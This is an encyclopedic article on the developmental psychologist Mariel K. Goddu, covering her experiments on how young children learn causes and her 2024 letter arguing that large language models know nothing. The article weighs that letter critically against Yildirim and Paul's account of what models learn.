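# Mariel K. Goddu: from research on children's causal learning to the philosophy of AI

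## Education and academic posts

Mariel K. Goddu is a developmental psychologist who has moved into philosophy. Goddu completed a first doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley, on how young children work out what causes what, and is working on a second, in philosophy, at Stanford University. In 2024 Goddu was first author, with Noë and Thompson, of *LLMs don’t know anything*, a short letter in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*. The letter replies to two researchers who had credited large language models with a kind of knowledge.

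A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict the next piece of text, and usually train further to follow instructions or carry out tasks. Causal learning is finding out what makes things happen, rather than just which things tend to occur together. Alison Gopnik, the Berkeley psychologist who supervised Goddu's first doctorate, uses smoking to explain the difference in her encyclopedia entry *Causal Learning* (2024). Nicotine-stained fingers help predict lung cancer because the two tend to occur together. Quitting smoking lowers the risk of the disease, but washing the hands doesn't change it.

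A learner can predict an outcome well without knowing what would change it. In their 2024 review article, *The development of human causal learning and reasoning*, Goddu and Gopnik point out that someone who expects a B after ABCABCABCA need not know what produces the sequence or what would alter it. They were writing about associative learning in animals, but LLMs also learn by predicting the next item, so a psychologist of early childhood has something to contribute to the dispute about them. For some twenty years, researchers in Goddu's field have been devising ways to distinguish a child who merely expects an event from one who understands how to bring it about. Gopnik added in July 2024 that even very large models seemed to have particular difficulty with causal inference, though her observation was about the models of the time and is now dated.

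### Yale: what people think they know

Goddu took a BA in psychology at Yale in 2013 and stayed on from May 2013 to April 2015 as manager and research assistant of Frank Keil's Cognition and Development Lab. The publications from this collaboration listed in Goddu's June 2023 CV are all about how people judge their own knowledge. Several, with Kristi Lockhart as first author, examine what children believe they could learn unaided, how much they expect to learn in a year, and how they view boasting.

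*Searching for explanations* (2015), by Matthew Fisher, Goddu and Keil, is the paper from Keil's lab that deals most with technology. Some adults searched the internet for answers to explanatory questions, such as why Swiss cheese has holes or how tornadoes form, while others dealt with the same questions without searching. Both groups then rated how well they could explain the answers to a second set of unrelated questions. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings. In a later account for general readers, Fisher counts nine experiments and calls the result an illusion. The three researchers interpret it as people losing track of the difference between what they know and what they can find.

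Fisher, Goddu and Keil showed that searching raised people's self-assessments, but they did not score anyone's explanations. They therefore could not tell which group's self-assessments were more accurate, since people who had not searched might have been too modest. In 2021 the German psychologist Stephanie Pieschl addressed this gap by having participants write out answers to the same questions and scoring them. People who used the internet overestimated the quality of their answers, and by more than people who worked from memory.

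Mattes and Pieschl (2022), in *An Alignment of Standards Enhances Metacognitive Judgment Accuracy in Explanatory Knowledge Tasks*, repeated the scored version with 166 people. Each participant had fifteen minutes to answer one question with internet access and fifteen minutes to answer another without it. They rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 7 before and after writing it. Two raters who did not know the condition marked each answer from 0 to 7, and the researchers subtracted the mark from the confidence rating. The average overestimate before writing was 0.60 points with the internet and 0.25 without it, compared with 0.55 and 0.25 after writing.

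These differences are small, at 0.19 and 0.16 standard deviations, about a third of the 0.55 that Pieschl had found the year before. The reported p-values, .031 and .035, come from one-sided tests. That is defensible because the researchers had preregistered a directional prediction, but two-sided tests on the same figures would give roughly .06 and .07 and miss the usual threshold. Overestimation also shrank once participants had seen the marking scheme, so some of it probably came from people judging their explanations by a laxer standard than the raters did, which has little to do with the internet.

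Another problem with treating this as support for the 2015 paper is that Mattes and Pieschl asked people about answers they were writing with internet access. A person can be too confident about such an answer without confusing information on the internet with their own knowledge. The study also did not test for the carry-over to unrelated questions, which was the striking part of the original finding.

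Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, stayed closer to the original question. In four experiments they compared people who searched for explanations with people who read the same explanations without searching, and the searchers again rated their ability to explain more highly. Pictures on the web pages made no difference. In the last experiment, some participants did no searching but saw a list of search hits with snippets of preview text before they read the explanations. They were as confident as the people who had searched. Eliseev and Marsh think that glimpsing the text in advance makes it feel familiar later. If they are right, the effect is real but comes from the preview rather than from a blurred boundary between mind and machine, and a preview on paper might also produce it.

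One attempt failed to find conclusive evidence that searching online changes how people judge their own knowledge. Bittner and Storm (2021) report this in a conference abstract, *Online Search Begets Online Search, but Not Always Inflated Metacognitive Judgments of Knowledge*, though they did find that searching made people more likely to search again. The abstract gives no figures, so it cannot outweigh four experiments, but it fits with the small effects in the German data. The safest conclusion is that searching can modestly raise people's confidence in what they know under some conditions.

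The paper matters to Goddu's later career mainly because of its subject, the difference between having access to an explanation and understanding it. A similar distinction appears nine years later in the dispute about LLMs. The work also involved some philosophy from the start. Conference posters on it in 2014 had the subtitle "Illusions of the extended mind", after the philosophical thesis that notebooks, phones and other aids can be literally part of a person's mind. Fisher was first author of both the posters and the paper, so the subtitle doesn't prove what Goddu in particular was thinking at the time.

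### Berkeley: a doctorate on causal inference

Goddu received a PhD in developmental psychology from Berkeley in 2020. Gopnik advised the dissertation, *Abstract Causal Inference in Early Childhood*, which grew out of experiments with toddlers and preschoolers. The committee also included the psychologists Steve Piantadosi and Mahesh Srinivasan and the philosopher John Campbell.

Campbell's presence is one of several signs that philosophy was part of Goddu's work well before the second doctorate. From 2017 onwards, Goddu presented at meetings of the Society for Philosophy and Psychology, usually on the same experiments presented at psychology conferences. Only one talk dealt with AI. In 2020 Gopnik, Goddu and the psychologist Caren Walker spoke on relational reasoning "in children and AI" at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main research meetings in that field.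 Goddu taught psychology in these years, including an introductory course at San Quentin prison in 2019 with Maedbh King.

### Harvard: games for fun and games to win

From September 2020 to September 2022, Goddu was a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard in the Computation, Cognition and Development Lab of Tomer Ullman, who studies the mind with computational models. The main project there was on play. A $233,999 grant from the Templeton World Charity Foundation supported Ullman's research on play from February 2020 to April 2022. According to the funder's summary, *Play, a Computational Perspective*, researchers have tested many times, and found hard to substantiate, the common belief that children sharpen their ability to learn when they spend hours on a Lego rocket or an imaginary restaurant.

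Goddu and colleagues studied what children aim for when they play. They gave children a game-design task and compared their design choices for playing "for fun" and playing "to win". Goddu lists the resulting paper under the title "Fun isn't easy", and its subtitle states the finding that children optimize for difficulty when the aim is fun. Joshua Rule shares first authorship, and Gopnik and Ullman are among the other authors. The team presented the work at several conferences in 2022, and the manuscript was still in preparation in June 2023.

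The two aims favor different choices. A child who cares only about winning should make the game easy, so a child who makes it harder is giving up likely wins for something else. The contrast between the two instructions shows that the choice depends on the aim and isn't just a general taste for hard games. It is less clear what children want from a harder game. It could be the chance to learn or simply relief from boredom, and the choice would look the same either way. A preference for difficulty also doesn't answer the funder's original question, since children could seek out challenges in play and still learn no more from them than from other activities.

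While at Harvard, Goddu also returned to Berkeley as a guest lecturer, giving two lectures in the philosopher Alva Noë's autumn 2021 course on the philosophy of mind. Both were on Hans Jonas, a twentieth-century philosopher who traced purpose and value to the needs of living organisms, and one covered his critique of cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in animals and machines. Noë co-authored the letter on LLMs three years later. The lectures are the earliest entry in the CV to connect life, purpose and machines. Judging by the dates and titles, Goddu's doubts about machine minds probably took shape before the public argument over chatbots began, but the dates don't show how far Jonas or Noë changed Goddu's mind.

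### Berlin and Stanford: the move into philosophy

In October 2022 Goddu went to Berlin as an Alexander von Humboldt postdoctoral fellow, based at the philosophy institute of the Freie Universität and at the research centre Human Abilities. Two Berlin universities ran the centre jointly under the philosophers Dominik Perler and Barbara Vetter, with funding from the German Research Foundation (DFG). It lasted from April 2020 to December 2025, according to the Humboldt University of Berlin's project page, *ASC 2909/1*.

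The centre's members asked what an ability is, how anyone can tell that a person has one, and which abilities a person needs in order to know things or to act freely. Abilities also matter in ordinary life. A court may have to decide whether a defendant was capable of rational choice, and a teacher tries to give pupils abilities they lack. Philosophers use the same notion when they say that a free agent is one who could have acted otherwise, or that knowing something takes a certain competence.

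A second phase of funding supported research on the limits of abilities. According to the DFG's project description, *FOR 2909*, the researchers plan to examine the long-standing practice of comparing human abilities with unlimited ones: God's in much of the history of philosophy, and a perfectly rational agent's in much of today's decision theory. They also plan to ask how outside factors, from the human body to social circumstances, limit abilities, and when people should try to overcome a limit or learn to live with it. The centre worked with psychologists, legal scholars and educational researchers as well as philosophers, so a fellow with a doctorate in child development was not unusual there.

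Goddu's talks from the Berlin period show what a psychologist of causal learning could bring to such a place. A claim that someone can open a door is a claim about what would happen if they tried, and a child who learns causes is learning claims of that sort. In 2022 Goddu spoke on "Having a sense of the possible" and "Knowing what to do", and organised a workshop with the researcher J. S. Phillips on modal thought, which is thought about what could or must be the case. By 2023 the titles of the talks were about biology. One talk treated cognition as "a biological phenomenon", and another, with Beate Krickel, was about what makes a mental trait the same trait in different species.

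Goddu's CV from the summer of 2023 lists a second doctorate, at Stanford University, starting in autumn 2024 and expected to finish in autumn 2029. The same CV already has "PhD Student, Stanford University" under the name at the top. Stanford had probably admitted Goddu by then, and the fellowship, which ran until 2024, came first.

Because of the overlap, the affiliations on Goddu's papers do not reliably show where Goddu was working at a given date. The review with Gopnik lists Stanford's philosophy department ahead of the two Berlin addresses, although it came out before the Stanford programme was due to begin. A 2025 comment against "AI welfare", the idea that AI systems might have interests that deserve protection, gives a Harvard affiliation in the preprint and a Stanford one in the accepted version. The Harvard fellowship had ended in September 2022, so the accepted version agrees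 with the rest of the record.

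## Experiments on how young children learn causes

When a barometer's needle drops, a storm is often coming. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also brings the storm, so someone who watches only the needle can forecast the weather fairly well. But pushing the needle down with a finger won't bring rain. Interventionism, a view of causation that the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed around 2000, builds on this contrast. It holds that X causes Y if some intervention on X would change Y. An intervention is an action that changes one thing from outside in order to see or bring about a change in another. Pushing the needle is an intervention on it because the push sets its position regardless of the air pressure.

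In Pearl's notation, P(storm | needle low) is the probability of a storm when someone sees that the needle is low, which is higher than the ordinary probability, P(storm). P(storm | do(needle low)) is the probability of a storm when someone has forced the needle down, which equals P(storm). The needle makes no difference to the weather, while the air pressure does. Difference-making means that changing a variable would change an outcome, even if nobody is able to make the change. Goddu and Gopnik's 2024 review gives the example of the moon, which causes the tides because moving it would alter them.

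This definition lets psychologists test children who are too young to explain what they think. The experimenter asks the child to make something happen instead of relying on what the child seems to expect. Experimenters often use a "blicket detector", a box that plays music or lights up when certain blocks are placed on it. Children watch someone try a few blocks, then choose blocks to set it off themselves. Goddu describes the Berkeley dissertation as research on whether two- to five-year-olds can learn from difference-making evidence and use it to produce effects they haven't seen before.

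### Choosing what to change

In most of these experiments, the researchers decide in advance which things might matter. A child in front of a blicket detector knows that the game is about blocks. But in everyday life, a child who wants a new toy to work has to decide whether to try the button, the lid or the batteries. Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. In *Learning what to change*, Goddu and Gopnik (2020) asked whether children aged three to five could solve it from very little evidence.

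The task was about growing seeds. Changing the color of a watering can between pink and yellow affected whether a seed grew, but changing the pattern on the flower pot from stripes to polka dots did not. When the children then had to make a new kind of seed grow, they chose to change the can. According to Goddu and Gopnik's review, children as young as three did this even when the options were entirely new to them, such as a purple can and a checkered pot.

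The purple can was new, so a child who had learned only that pink cans go with growing seeds would have had no reason to pick it. Remembering which objects were present when a seed grew would not have helped either, if there was a can and a pot each time. The can stood out because changing it had changed the result. Goddu and Gopnik conclude that children expect a variable that made a difference in one system to make a difference in another, and expect new changes to that variable to have new effects. Preschoolers also seem to assume that each distinct cause has its own effect, which would explain why they choose a new color of can for a new kind of seed.

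The children made a sensible guess, since the new seed could have depended on the pot. A simpler process might also lead to the same choice. Perhaps children pay more attention to whatever was changing when something interesting happened, and go back to it later. They would still be learning about a kind of variable and not just about pink cans, but they wouldn't need much of an idea of what a cause is.

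### Wizards and analogies

Causes can also share an abstract form. A pump that inflates a balloon and one that inflates a tire both make something bigger, although a balloon and a tire look nothing alike. Preschoolers usually do badly when asked to match things by such relations. If they see a picture of a small animal next to a big one, they tend to pick another picture with the same animal, even if the sizes are wrong. In one earlier study, three- and four-year-olds did this more than nine times out of ten.

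Goddu, Lombrozo and Gopnik (2020), in *Transformations and transfer*, tested whether children would do better if the relation resulted from a cause. They ran four experiments with 168 children aged about three and four. In the first, an experimenter introduced a wizard called Gwen and showed a card with a small apple and a larger apple. The experimenter explained that when Gwen waved her wand, she turned "this into this". A second card showed a dog that had grown. The child then had to say whether Gwen would next flatten the apple, a familiar object, or enlarge a die, a new object changed in the same way as before. Each child heard six such stories, with changes of size, number, color and orientation.

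Other children saw the same cards without wizards and had to say which new card "goes best" with the earlier ones. The table gives the share of choices that followed the relation in each version of the task. Each group had 24 children, and guessing would give 50 percent.

| Version of the task | Choices that followed the relation |
|---|---|
| Cards, with wizards | 66% |
| Cards, no wizards | 19% |
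| Animations, with wizards | 73% |
| Animations, with wizards, change reversed at the end | 73% |
| Animations, with wizards, same object in both options | 71% |
| Same object in both options, change reversed at the end | 62–65% |
| Animations, no wizards | 33% |

The wizards raised the rate by 40 to 47 percentage points in the first experiment, depending on which of the manuscript's figures one uses. The older children accounted for most of the success. Three-year-olds chose the relation 55 percent of the time with the wizards, no better than guessing, but reached 72 percent when animations replaced the cards.

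Each later experiment addressed a possible objection. The die was always new and the apple always familiar, so children might have picked the die because they liked novelty, or because Gwen hadn't changed it yet. Goddu and colleagues therefore showed the same object in both options, growing in one and flattening in the other, and children still chose the right change 71 percent of the time. Movement on the screen might also have made the relation easier to see, so the researchers kept the animations and removed the wizards. The rate fell to 33 percent, below chance.

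The reversed versions tested whether children had learned a more general idea. After watching Gwen enlarge two things, children tended to expect her to shrink a third rather than flatten it, as if they had learned that her magic was about size. For the group in which novelty couldn't help, the manuscript gives two different averages, equivalent to 62 and 65 percent. Both are above chance but lower than the 73 percent in the earlier reversed task. The difference between the two tasks was not statistically significant, so novelty may or may not have contributed to the higher figure.

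These experiments are good evidence that three- and four-year-olds can reason about abstract relations. It is less clear why the wizards helped. Goddu and colleagues suggest that thinking about a cause involves comparing how things were before and after, so the child notices the relation without prompting. They also consider that the wizard may work like a shared name, encouraging children to compare the two examples, and that children may find it easier to follow one object through a change than to relate two separate objects.

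The question at the end of the task may also explain the result. Children asked "What do you think she's going to do next?" had to predict what Gwen would do, while those asked "which goes best" had to judge similarity, and matching an apple with an apple is a reasonable answer to that. The wizard groups heard both a different story and a different question, so the experiments can't separate the two effects. A wizard is also a person with wishes, and some children explained their answers by saying that she liked doing it. Goddu and colleagues propose repeating the task with a machine instead of the wizard, to find out whether children need a person or just a cause.

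### Two explanations for the same music

A learner looking for a cause often has to keep several possibilities in mind. If a car won't start, for example, the cause could be the battery or an empty tank. Some psychologists doubt that young children can consider more than one possibility at once. When an experimenter drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y, it may come out on either side. Fewer than half of children under four put a hand under each opening on the first try. One explanation is that they imagine the ball coming out on one side and mistake their guess for a fact.

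Goddu and Caren Walker studied this problem in experiments published in 2021. 104 toddlers between 18 and 30 months old and 109 adults watched an experimenter put four pairs of blocks on a box that sometimes played music. The pairs were AB, CC, DA and EE, where matching letters mean identical blocks. The box played music for AB and DA and stayed silent for the others. This evidence equally supports the rule that block A makes the music and the rule that any two different blocks make it.

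In the first toddler experiment, 28 children chose between a new pair of different blocks and a new pair of identical blocks, and 79 percent chose the different blocks. Another 28 chose between block A and a block that had been on the box only once when it played, and 75 percent chose A. The figures for adults were 100 and 74 percent. Toddlers who answered correctly were on average two months younger than those who did not, which fits earlier evidence that children come to prefer explanations in terms of single objects as they get older.

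The choice between new pairs is more informative. A toddler could choose block A just because it had been there each time the music played. But remembering particular blocks couldn't help with the new pairs, because none of those blocks had been on the box before. Some of the toddlers must therefore have learned something about the relation between the blocks.

These results don't show that any one child had both rules in mind. In a second experiment, the researchers asked 48 toddlers both questions, and half got both right. Guessing would produce only 25 percent, so the researchers concluded that toddlers can hold two possibilities in mind and switch between them.

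However, comparing the toddlers' answers with guessing is too weak a test of whether they track both rules. A toddler who has learned only that A makes the music will answer the question about A correctly and guess about the new pairs, while one who has learned only the rule about different blocks will do the reverse. Either child gets both questions right half the time, which is exactly what the researchers found. If the toddlers divided evenly between the two rules, about 75 percent would answer any single question correctly, and the rates in the two experiments ran from 67 to 79 percent. The results therefore fit toddlers who learn one rule about as well as they fit toddlers who track both. The adults provide better evidence of flexible switching, since 71 percent answered both questions correctly.

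The toddlers' success would not contradict the findings with the tube, because both rules about the blocks could be true together, whereas a ball can come out on only one side. Preparing for both sides is also harder than choosing a tray of blocks. Children may be able to consider two explanations before they can prepare for two incompatible events.

### From acting to understanding causes

In the wizard and music-box experiments, someone always waved a wand or put blocks on a box. Goddu and Gopnik emphasize the role of such actions in their 2024 review. They argue that children first understand causes through their own and other people's actions, and only later come to think of causes as part of a world that operates independently of anyone's actions.

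Their account begins with what children have in common with other animals. Even earthworms and fish can tell changes in sensation that they cause themselves from those caused by their surroundings. Many animals also learn to predict events, and many learn the effects of their own actions. A dog that gets excited at the sound of a key in the lock is only predicting that its owner will appear, but a dog that barks to be let out is changing one thing in order to change another, which Goddu and Gopnik count as a simple form of causal understanding. The distinction between predicting and intervening also appears in the letter on LLMs.

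Goddu and Gopnik then describe adult human understanding as "depersonalized" and "decontextualized". The more depersonalized it is, the less it depends on anyone's actions. Suppose that shaking a branch makes fruit fall. An animal may know this only about its own shaking, which they call first-personal understanding. With third-personal understanding, it can learn the same thing by watching somebody else shake the branch. A person with impersonal understanding can see the wind bring down fruit and realize that shaking the branch by hand would work too.

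Decontextualized understanding is general, meaning that what someone learns with one object or in one place carries over to others. Chimpanzees use sticks to pull in food, but they may not understand what makes a stick useful. In one set of experiments, even after a researcher waved a rigid stick and a floppy one in front of them, the chimpanzees often picked the floppy one and kept trying to reach the food with it. An ability can be general without being independent of the animal's own actions, or independent without being general. For example, an animal's eyes can follow a moving object no matter who set it moving, but that skill applies to a narrow range of situations. Learning by reward is more general because it works with all sorts of objects, but it teaches the animal only about its own actions.

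Goddu and Gopnik don't treat the difference between humans and other animals as absolute. Apes that see a trail of yogurt drips near a hiding place take it as a clue only if the drips appeared after someone hid the yogurt. *What happened?* (2021) compares preschoolers with capuchin monkeys, with similarly mixed results. By age four, children could use visible traces to work out where a reward was, while younger children and monkeys did no better than chance on the first trial of a new version of the task. With more experience, the monkeys could apply what they had learned when the order of events was reversed, but only with traces the food had physically caused, not with arbitrary signs.

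The review sets out a rough sequence for human infants. By three months at the latest, a baby with a ribbon tied from one foot to a mobile learns to kick to make it move, but has to learn again if the ribbon is moved to the other foot. By nine months, babies copy new actions they have seen other people use to produce an effect. At fourteen months, babies who have watched an adult light up a box by pressing their head against it will do the same. If the adult's hands were wrapped in a blanket, the babies use their hands instead, so they seem to have understood what the adult was trying to do.

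The main evidence for the last stage comes from experiments with a toy car. Children saw the car hit a block, and then an egg-shaped object lit up. When the car hit a different block, nothing happened. Some children saw a person push the car and others saw it move by itself. Two- and three-year-olds in both groups learned what to expect, and looked towards the egg when the car hit the right block. The experimenter then asked them to make the egg light up. Those who had seen a person push the car pushed it into the correct block, but those who had seen it move by itself did not. Four-year-olds succeeded in both groups.

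The toddlers who didn't push the car had learned to predict the light but didn't use that knowledge to produce it. Goddu and Gopnik infer that before about age four, children see people as making things happen and treat other events as sequences to anticipate. But toddlers also succeeded with a car that moved by itself if the experimenter said that the car "makes it go". They may therefore already be able to think of a car as a cause, but have trouble working out which regularities are causal without being told.

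The ages in this sequence come from experiments, but only two studies, which used different methods, support the claim about toddlers and events that don't involve people. Most children in the wider literature came from Western, educated and relatively rich societies, though one study found that four- and five-year-olds from low-income families in Peru and the United States learned causes as well as middle-class American children. The explanation of how children get from one stage to the next is mostly theory. Goddu and Gopnik suggest that babies may first connect their own goals and actions with other people's, and that children may then gradually extend the idea of a cause from people to things. Play, conversation and a long, protected childhood would give them many chances to do so.

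Some experiments support part of this. Three-month-olds who can't yet grasp objects can pick them up if they wear mittens covered in Velcro. After some practice, they respond to another person's reaching much as six-month-olds do. Acting therefore seems to change how babies see other people's actions. No experiment in the review shows that what children learn by acting also leads them to understand natural causes, such as the wind and the tides.

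Researchers who believe in "core cognition", a set of concepts that humans have from birth or soon after, give a different account. They point out that babies of six or seven months respond to the difference between a collision, in which one object seems to launch another, and similar events that adults don't see as causal. Babies of about four months look longer when a solid object seems to have passed through a shelf. If these babies understand that one object can make another move, the idea of an impersonal cause doesn't have to develop from action.

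Goddu and Gopnik reply that the babies may just have learned what usually happens and notice when something unusual does. Babies' expectations also develop piece by piece. At four months they know that a short screen can't hide a tall object, but they don't realize that a short container can't hide one either until about seven months. Even two-year-olds who watch an object fall towards a hidden shelf will look for it under the shelf, as if it had gone straight through. Supporters of core cognition think these children know that it can't, but briefly lose track of that knowledge.

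Part of the disagreement is about what counts as evidence. Goddu and Gopnik credit babies with understanding a cause only when they use what they have seen to produce the effect. Eight-month-olds can learn that one picture predicts another in a pattern that fits a causal interpretation, but under this rule, where they look can't establish whether they think of the first picture as a cause. The rule is a reasonable guard against reading too much into a baby's gaze. It also favors the view that causal understanding begins with action, because babies can't show such understanding until they are able to act on it.

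Goddu and Gopnik propose an experiment for babies who are too young to control their limbs. A baby would hear someone make an unfamiliar sound that brings an attractive toy closer, and the researchers would see whether the baby makes the same sound to get the toy. If so, the baby would have learned a cause by watching another person before being able to reach for the toy.

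## The 2024 letter on what language models know

### The route to the letter

The letter came four years after Goddu's conference talk with Gopnik and Walker on children and AI. In it, Goddu and colleagues don't explain what prompted them or how they came to write together, but dates, places and references offer some clues.

Goddu's two lectures on Hans Jonas in Noë's course are one clue. One of them, "What good is need?", dealt with Jonas's essay "Cybernetics and purpose: A critique". Jonas argued that living things have purposes of their own because they must keep taking in matter and energy to stay alive. He thought a machine steered by feedback, such as a homing torpedo, serves its makers' purpose but has none of its own. The letter makes a closely similar claim, that LLMs "do not perform any of their own tasks; they perform our tasks". It doesn't cite Jonas, though, so the parallel is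 only suggestive.

Goddu and Noë also both had ties to the Freie Universität in Berlin. Goddu held the Humboldt fellowship there, and the letter lists Noë with both Berkeley and a Freie Universität research group, "Reorganizing Ourselves". The third author, Evan Thompson, is a philosopher at the University of British Columbia and a leading enactivist. Enactivists hold that a mind is something a living body does in its surroundings. *Projection or encounter?* (Hverven and Netland, 2021) discusses the movement's "Jonasian turn".

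The references suggest who contributed what. The letter cites a book by Noë and one co-written by Thompson for the claim that models are tools. It cites Goddu's review with Gopnik for the claim about how people come to understand causes. Goddu probably contributed the psychology of causal learning, but co-authors can cite each other's work for many reasons.

### Yildirim and Paul's two kinds of knowledge

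The letter answers an article in the same journal by the psychologist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul, both at Yale. In the preprint, *From task structures to world models*, Yildirim and Paul (2023) ask in what sense an LLM can have knowledge. They begin by granting it "instrumental knowledge", meaning that it can do a wide range of tasks that people set it, with answers that are often roughly true and relevant.

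Yildirim and Paul trace this ability to the way LLMs learn. Text on the internet is full of unlabelled tasks. "TL;DR" usually precedes a summary, and an English sentence beside its French equivalent is an example of translation. A model predicts the next word better if it infers which task the text involves. They think LLMs infer this "task structure" and use it to generate text.

People have something more, which Yildirim and Paul call worldly knowledge. Someone who knows that a ball will stay on top of a box more easily than a box on top of a ball can work out how the objects would move by using a world model, an internal representation that preserves the structure of real objects and processes. Yildirim and Paul asked GPT-4, an OpenAI model of the time, which arrangement was more stable, and it answered correctly ten times out of ten. When they changed the words to "sphere" and "cube",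 it answered wrongly eight times out of ten. Synonyms shouldn't make that difference to a system that represents the objects themselves. They suggest that GPT-4 may have been comparing how plausible the phrases were, given how often their words occur together. GPT-4 is long out of date, but the two questions still illustrate the distinction.

Yildirim and Paul think a system trained on text might get from one kind of knowledge to the other through compression. An LLM is too small to memorize its training text, so it has to find a shorter way to capture it. A good way to shorten a record of events is to work out the process behind them. For example, the rules for the orbits of the earth and moon take up less room than a table of every eclipse. People write about a world they perceive and act in, so the process behind their writing includes that world. Yildirim and Paul admit that it takes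 "a leap of faith" to believe that LLMs recover it.

Their best evidence comes from the board game Othello. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small language model on the moves of randomly played games, without telling it the rules or showing it a board. It learned to produce legal moves, and the researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. When they altered the board represented inside the model, its predicted moves changed to fit the new position.

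That last step is an intervention in the sense used in Goddu's field. It shows that the internal board helps produce the moves rather than just accompanying them. But the researchers, not the model, intervened, so the experiment can't show that the model understands what it is to change something.

Yildirim and Paul are cautious about generalizing the result. The model needed more than a million examples to learn Othello, a small game with a fixed set of squares and pieces. Most of the world has no such fixed set of parts. Work on ordinary language gave weaker results. In one study, the similarities between colors in a language model's internal representations correlated at only about 0.2 with the similarities people perceive. Yildirim and Paul conclude that LLMs will probably acquire only partial worldly knowledge in most realistic settings, because a detailed world model takes a lot of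 resources and many tasks don't require one.

### The reply

Goddu and colleagues object even to the modest part of this. They see LLMs as tools, like maps and abacuses. A map doesn't know the way home, they write, and an abacus isn't clever at arithmetic. It takes knowledge to make and use such tools, but the knowledge belongs to people.

They also take up the phrase "a leap of faith" and reply that the idea requires three absurd leaps. One is to suppose that a model of something could become the thing itself. ChatGPT seems to write a first draft because people designed it to seem like a writer. Another is to suppose that a system could gain causal knowledge by linking tokens according to their probabilities. Its output may reflect the truths of physics or arithmetic, but only people are in a position to know that. The third is to treat LLMs as agents, which act for goals of their own. Goddu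 and colleagues say that LLMs "do not really do anything at all".

The letter contains two separate arguments:

1. Only an agent can know anything. An LLM is a tool and not an agent, so it knows nothing.
2. Knowledge of the world depends on grasping that one thing makes another happen. Prediction from observations can't provide that grasp, however many observations there are. LLMs only predict, so they lack that knowledge.

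The argument about agents would alone justify the letter's title. The argument about prediction covers only causes and what depends on them, but it is easier to test.

Some of the disagreement is about the term "instrumental knowledge". Psychologists who study animal learning use it for what an animal knows about how its own actions change outcomes. A rat that presses a lever to get food may have this knowledge. Goddu and colleagues use the term this way and call Yildirim and Paul's use misleading. They have a point about the usual meaning, but if Yildirim and Paul called their version "task knowledge", the two sides would still disagree about whether being able to do many tasks is a way of knowing something.

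Goddu and colleagues also leave out the strongest evidence on the other side. They quote the admission about a leap of faith but don't mention the Othello example, which Yildirim and Paul present in the preprint as a sign that the leap is realistic. A critic could say that a board game is too simple to matter. The letter may not discuss the example because it is only about a page and a half long.

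### Colors on a wall

Goddu and colleagues explain the limits of prediction with colored lights. Someone who repeatedly sees green, yellow and red appear on a wall soon learns that green comes after red, but may still have no idea that a traffic light outside is producing the colors.

The example is more informative with two rooms. Each has a window with a curtain and a lamp on a shelf. In one room, the colors come from a traffic light outside and the lamp is off. In the other, the lamp cycles through the same three colors and there is no traffic light.

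| | Traffic light outside | Colored lamp inside |
|---|---|---|
| Next color after red | Green | Green |
| Someone draws the curtain | Colors disappear | Colors continue |
| Someone unplugs the lamp | Colors continue | Colors disappear |

In Pearl's notation, P(green next | red now) is 1 in both rooms, but P(colors | do(curtain drawn)) is 0 in the room with the traffic light outside and 1 in the room with the lamp. A person who watches only the wall can predict the next color perfectly in either room but can't tell which room it is, however many cycles they watch.

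Goddu and colleagues go further and say that no set of observations, however large, can support an understanding of making or doing. That doesn't follow from the example, because observations can include more than the wall. Suppose the watcher can also see the curtain, and a draft sometimes blows it shut. If the colors vanish each time, they probably come from outside, provided that nothing connects the draft with the lamp. Without touching the curtain, the watcher has learned what drawing it would do. Similarly, epidemiologists studying smoking couldn't assign people to smoke for thirty years, so they drew much of their evidence from people who had chosen whether to smoke.

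Goddu and colleagues could reply that epidemiologists already know what a cause is. They learned it as children by pushing and pulling things, and they bring that idea to their data. On this reading, the letter is about where the idea of making something happen comes from, and the objection about the draft would not apply.

Goddu and colleagues base that claim on evidence that children come to understand causes through their own and other people's actions. Even if this is right about children, it doesn't rule out other routes. The evidence is also incomplete, since supporters of core cognition think babies have some idea of physical causes before they can do much. Words can help too, as they did when an experimenter told toddlers that the self-moving toy car "makes it go". But those toddlers already had plenty of experience of acting, so the result doesn't show that words would be enough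 without it.

### Learning about causes from text

LLMs learn from a great deal of text about people changing things. Recipes, repair manuals and laboratory reports describe what someone did and what happened next. Yildirim and Paul make a related point by tracing text to people who perceive and take part in events. Although the model is trained to predict words, those words often record interventions, so the material is richer than a series of colors on a wall.

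In a story set in the room with the traffic light outside, the narrator draws the curtain, and the next sentence describes the wall. To predict that sentence well, a model has to predict that the colors will disappear, or that they will stay if the story is set in the other room. A model that did this reliably across many unfamiliar stories would give the same answers as someone who knew what the curtain did. It might be relying on familiar phrases, as GPT-4 perhaps did with the ball and the box, but new stories with unusual wording could test for that.

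The letter doesn't discuss text of this kind, but its description of tokens as "empty" suggests a possible reply. On this view, a sentence about a curtain is about a curtain only to someone who knows what curtains are, so to an LLM the report of an intervention is just another string of tokens. That reply is serious, but it depends on a theory of meaning that many philosophers and psychologists reject. Yildirim and Paul mention a rival theory in which a word gets its meaning directly from its relations to other words and only indirectly from things in the world. Steve Piantadosi, the first author of one of the works they cite for it, had sat on Goddu's dissertation committee.

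LLMs also learn by more than guessing what comes next. Yildirim and Paul point out that developers go on to train them with reinforcement learning. The model produces answers, and the developers adjust it so that answers with better ratings become more likely. This resembles operant conditioning, in which an animal repeats actions that have brought rewards. The letter itself uses operant conditioning as an example of how animals gain instrumental knowledge.

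The resemblance doesn't show what an LLM knows about the effects of its outputs. Psychologists have the same problem with rats trained to press a lever for food, and one of their tests is to make a rat ill after it eats that food. A rat that knows the lever brings the food will then press less, while a rat acting from habit will keep pressing. Training by reward can produce either kind of rat, so researchers would need comparable tests to find out which kind an LLM resembles.

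Some researchers try to measure whether AI models have made the step from prediction to understanding. MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* describes a project that compares the models with Kepler and Newton. Both could predict the paths of the planets, but Newton's laws also applied to falling objects and the tides. The lead author, Keyon Vafa, says the team is only asking "have they done it so far?", not whether AI can or will make that step. The answer could differ by model and subject, whereas the letter rules out the step for any system that learns by prediction.

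### Tools that act

The claim that LLMs don't do anything has become harder to defend since 2024. Developers now connect them to software that lets them search the web, edit files, run programs and choose the next step based on the results. Such a system does many things in the everyday sense, and it also does things in the interventionist sense, because changing the model's output would change the files on the computer.

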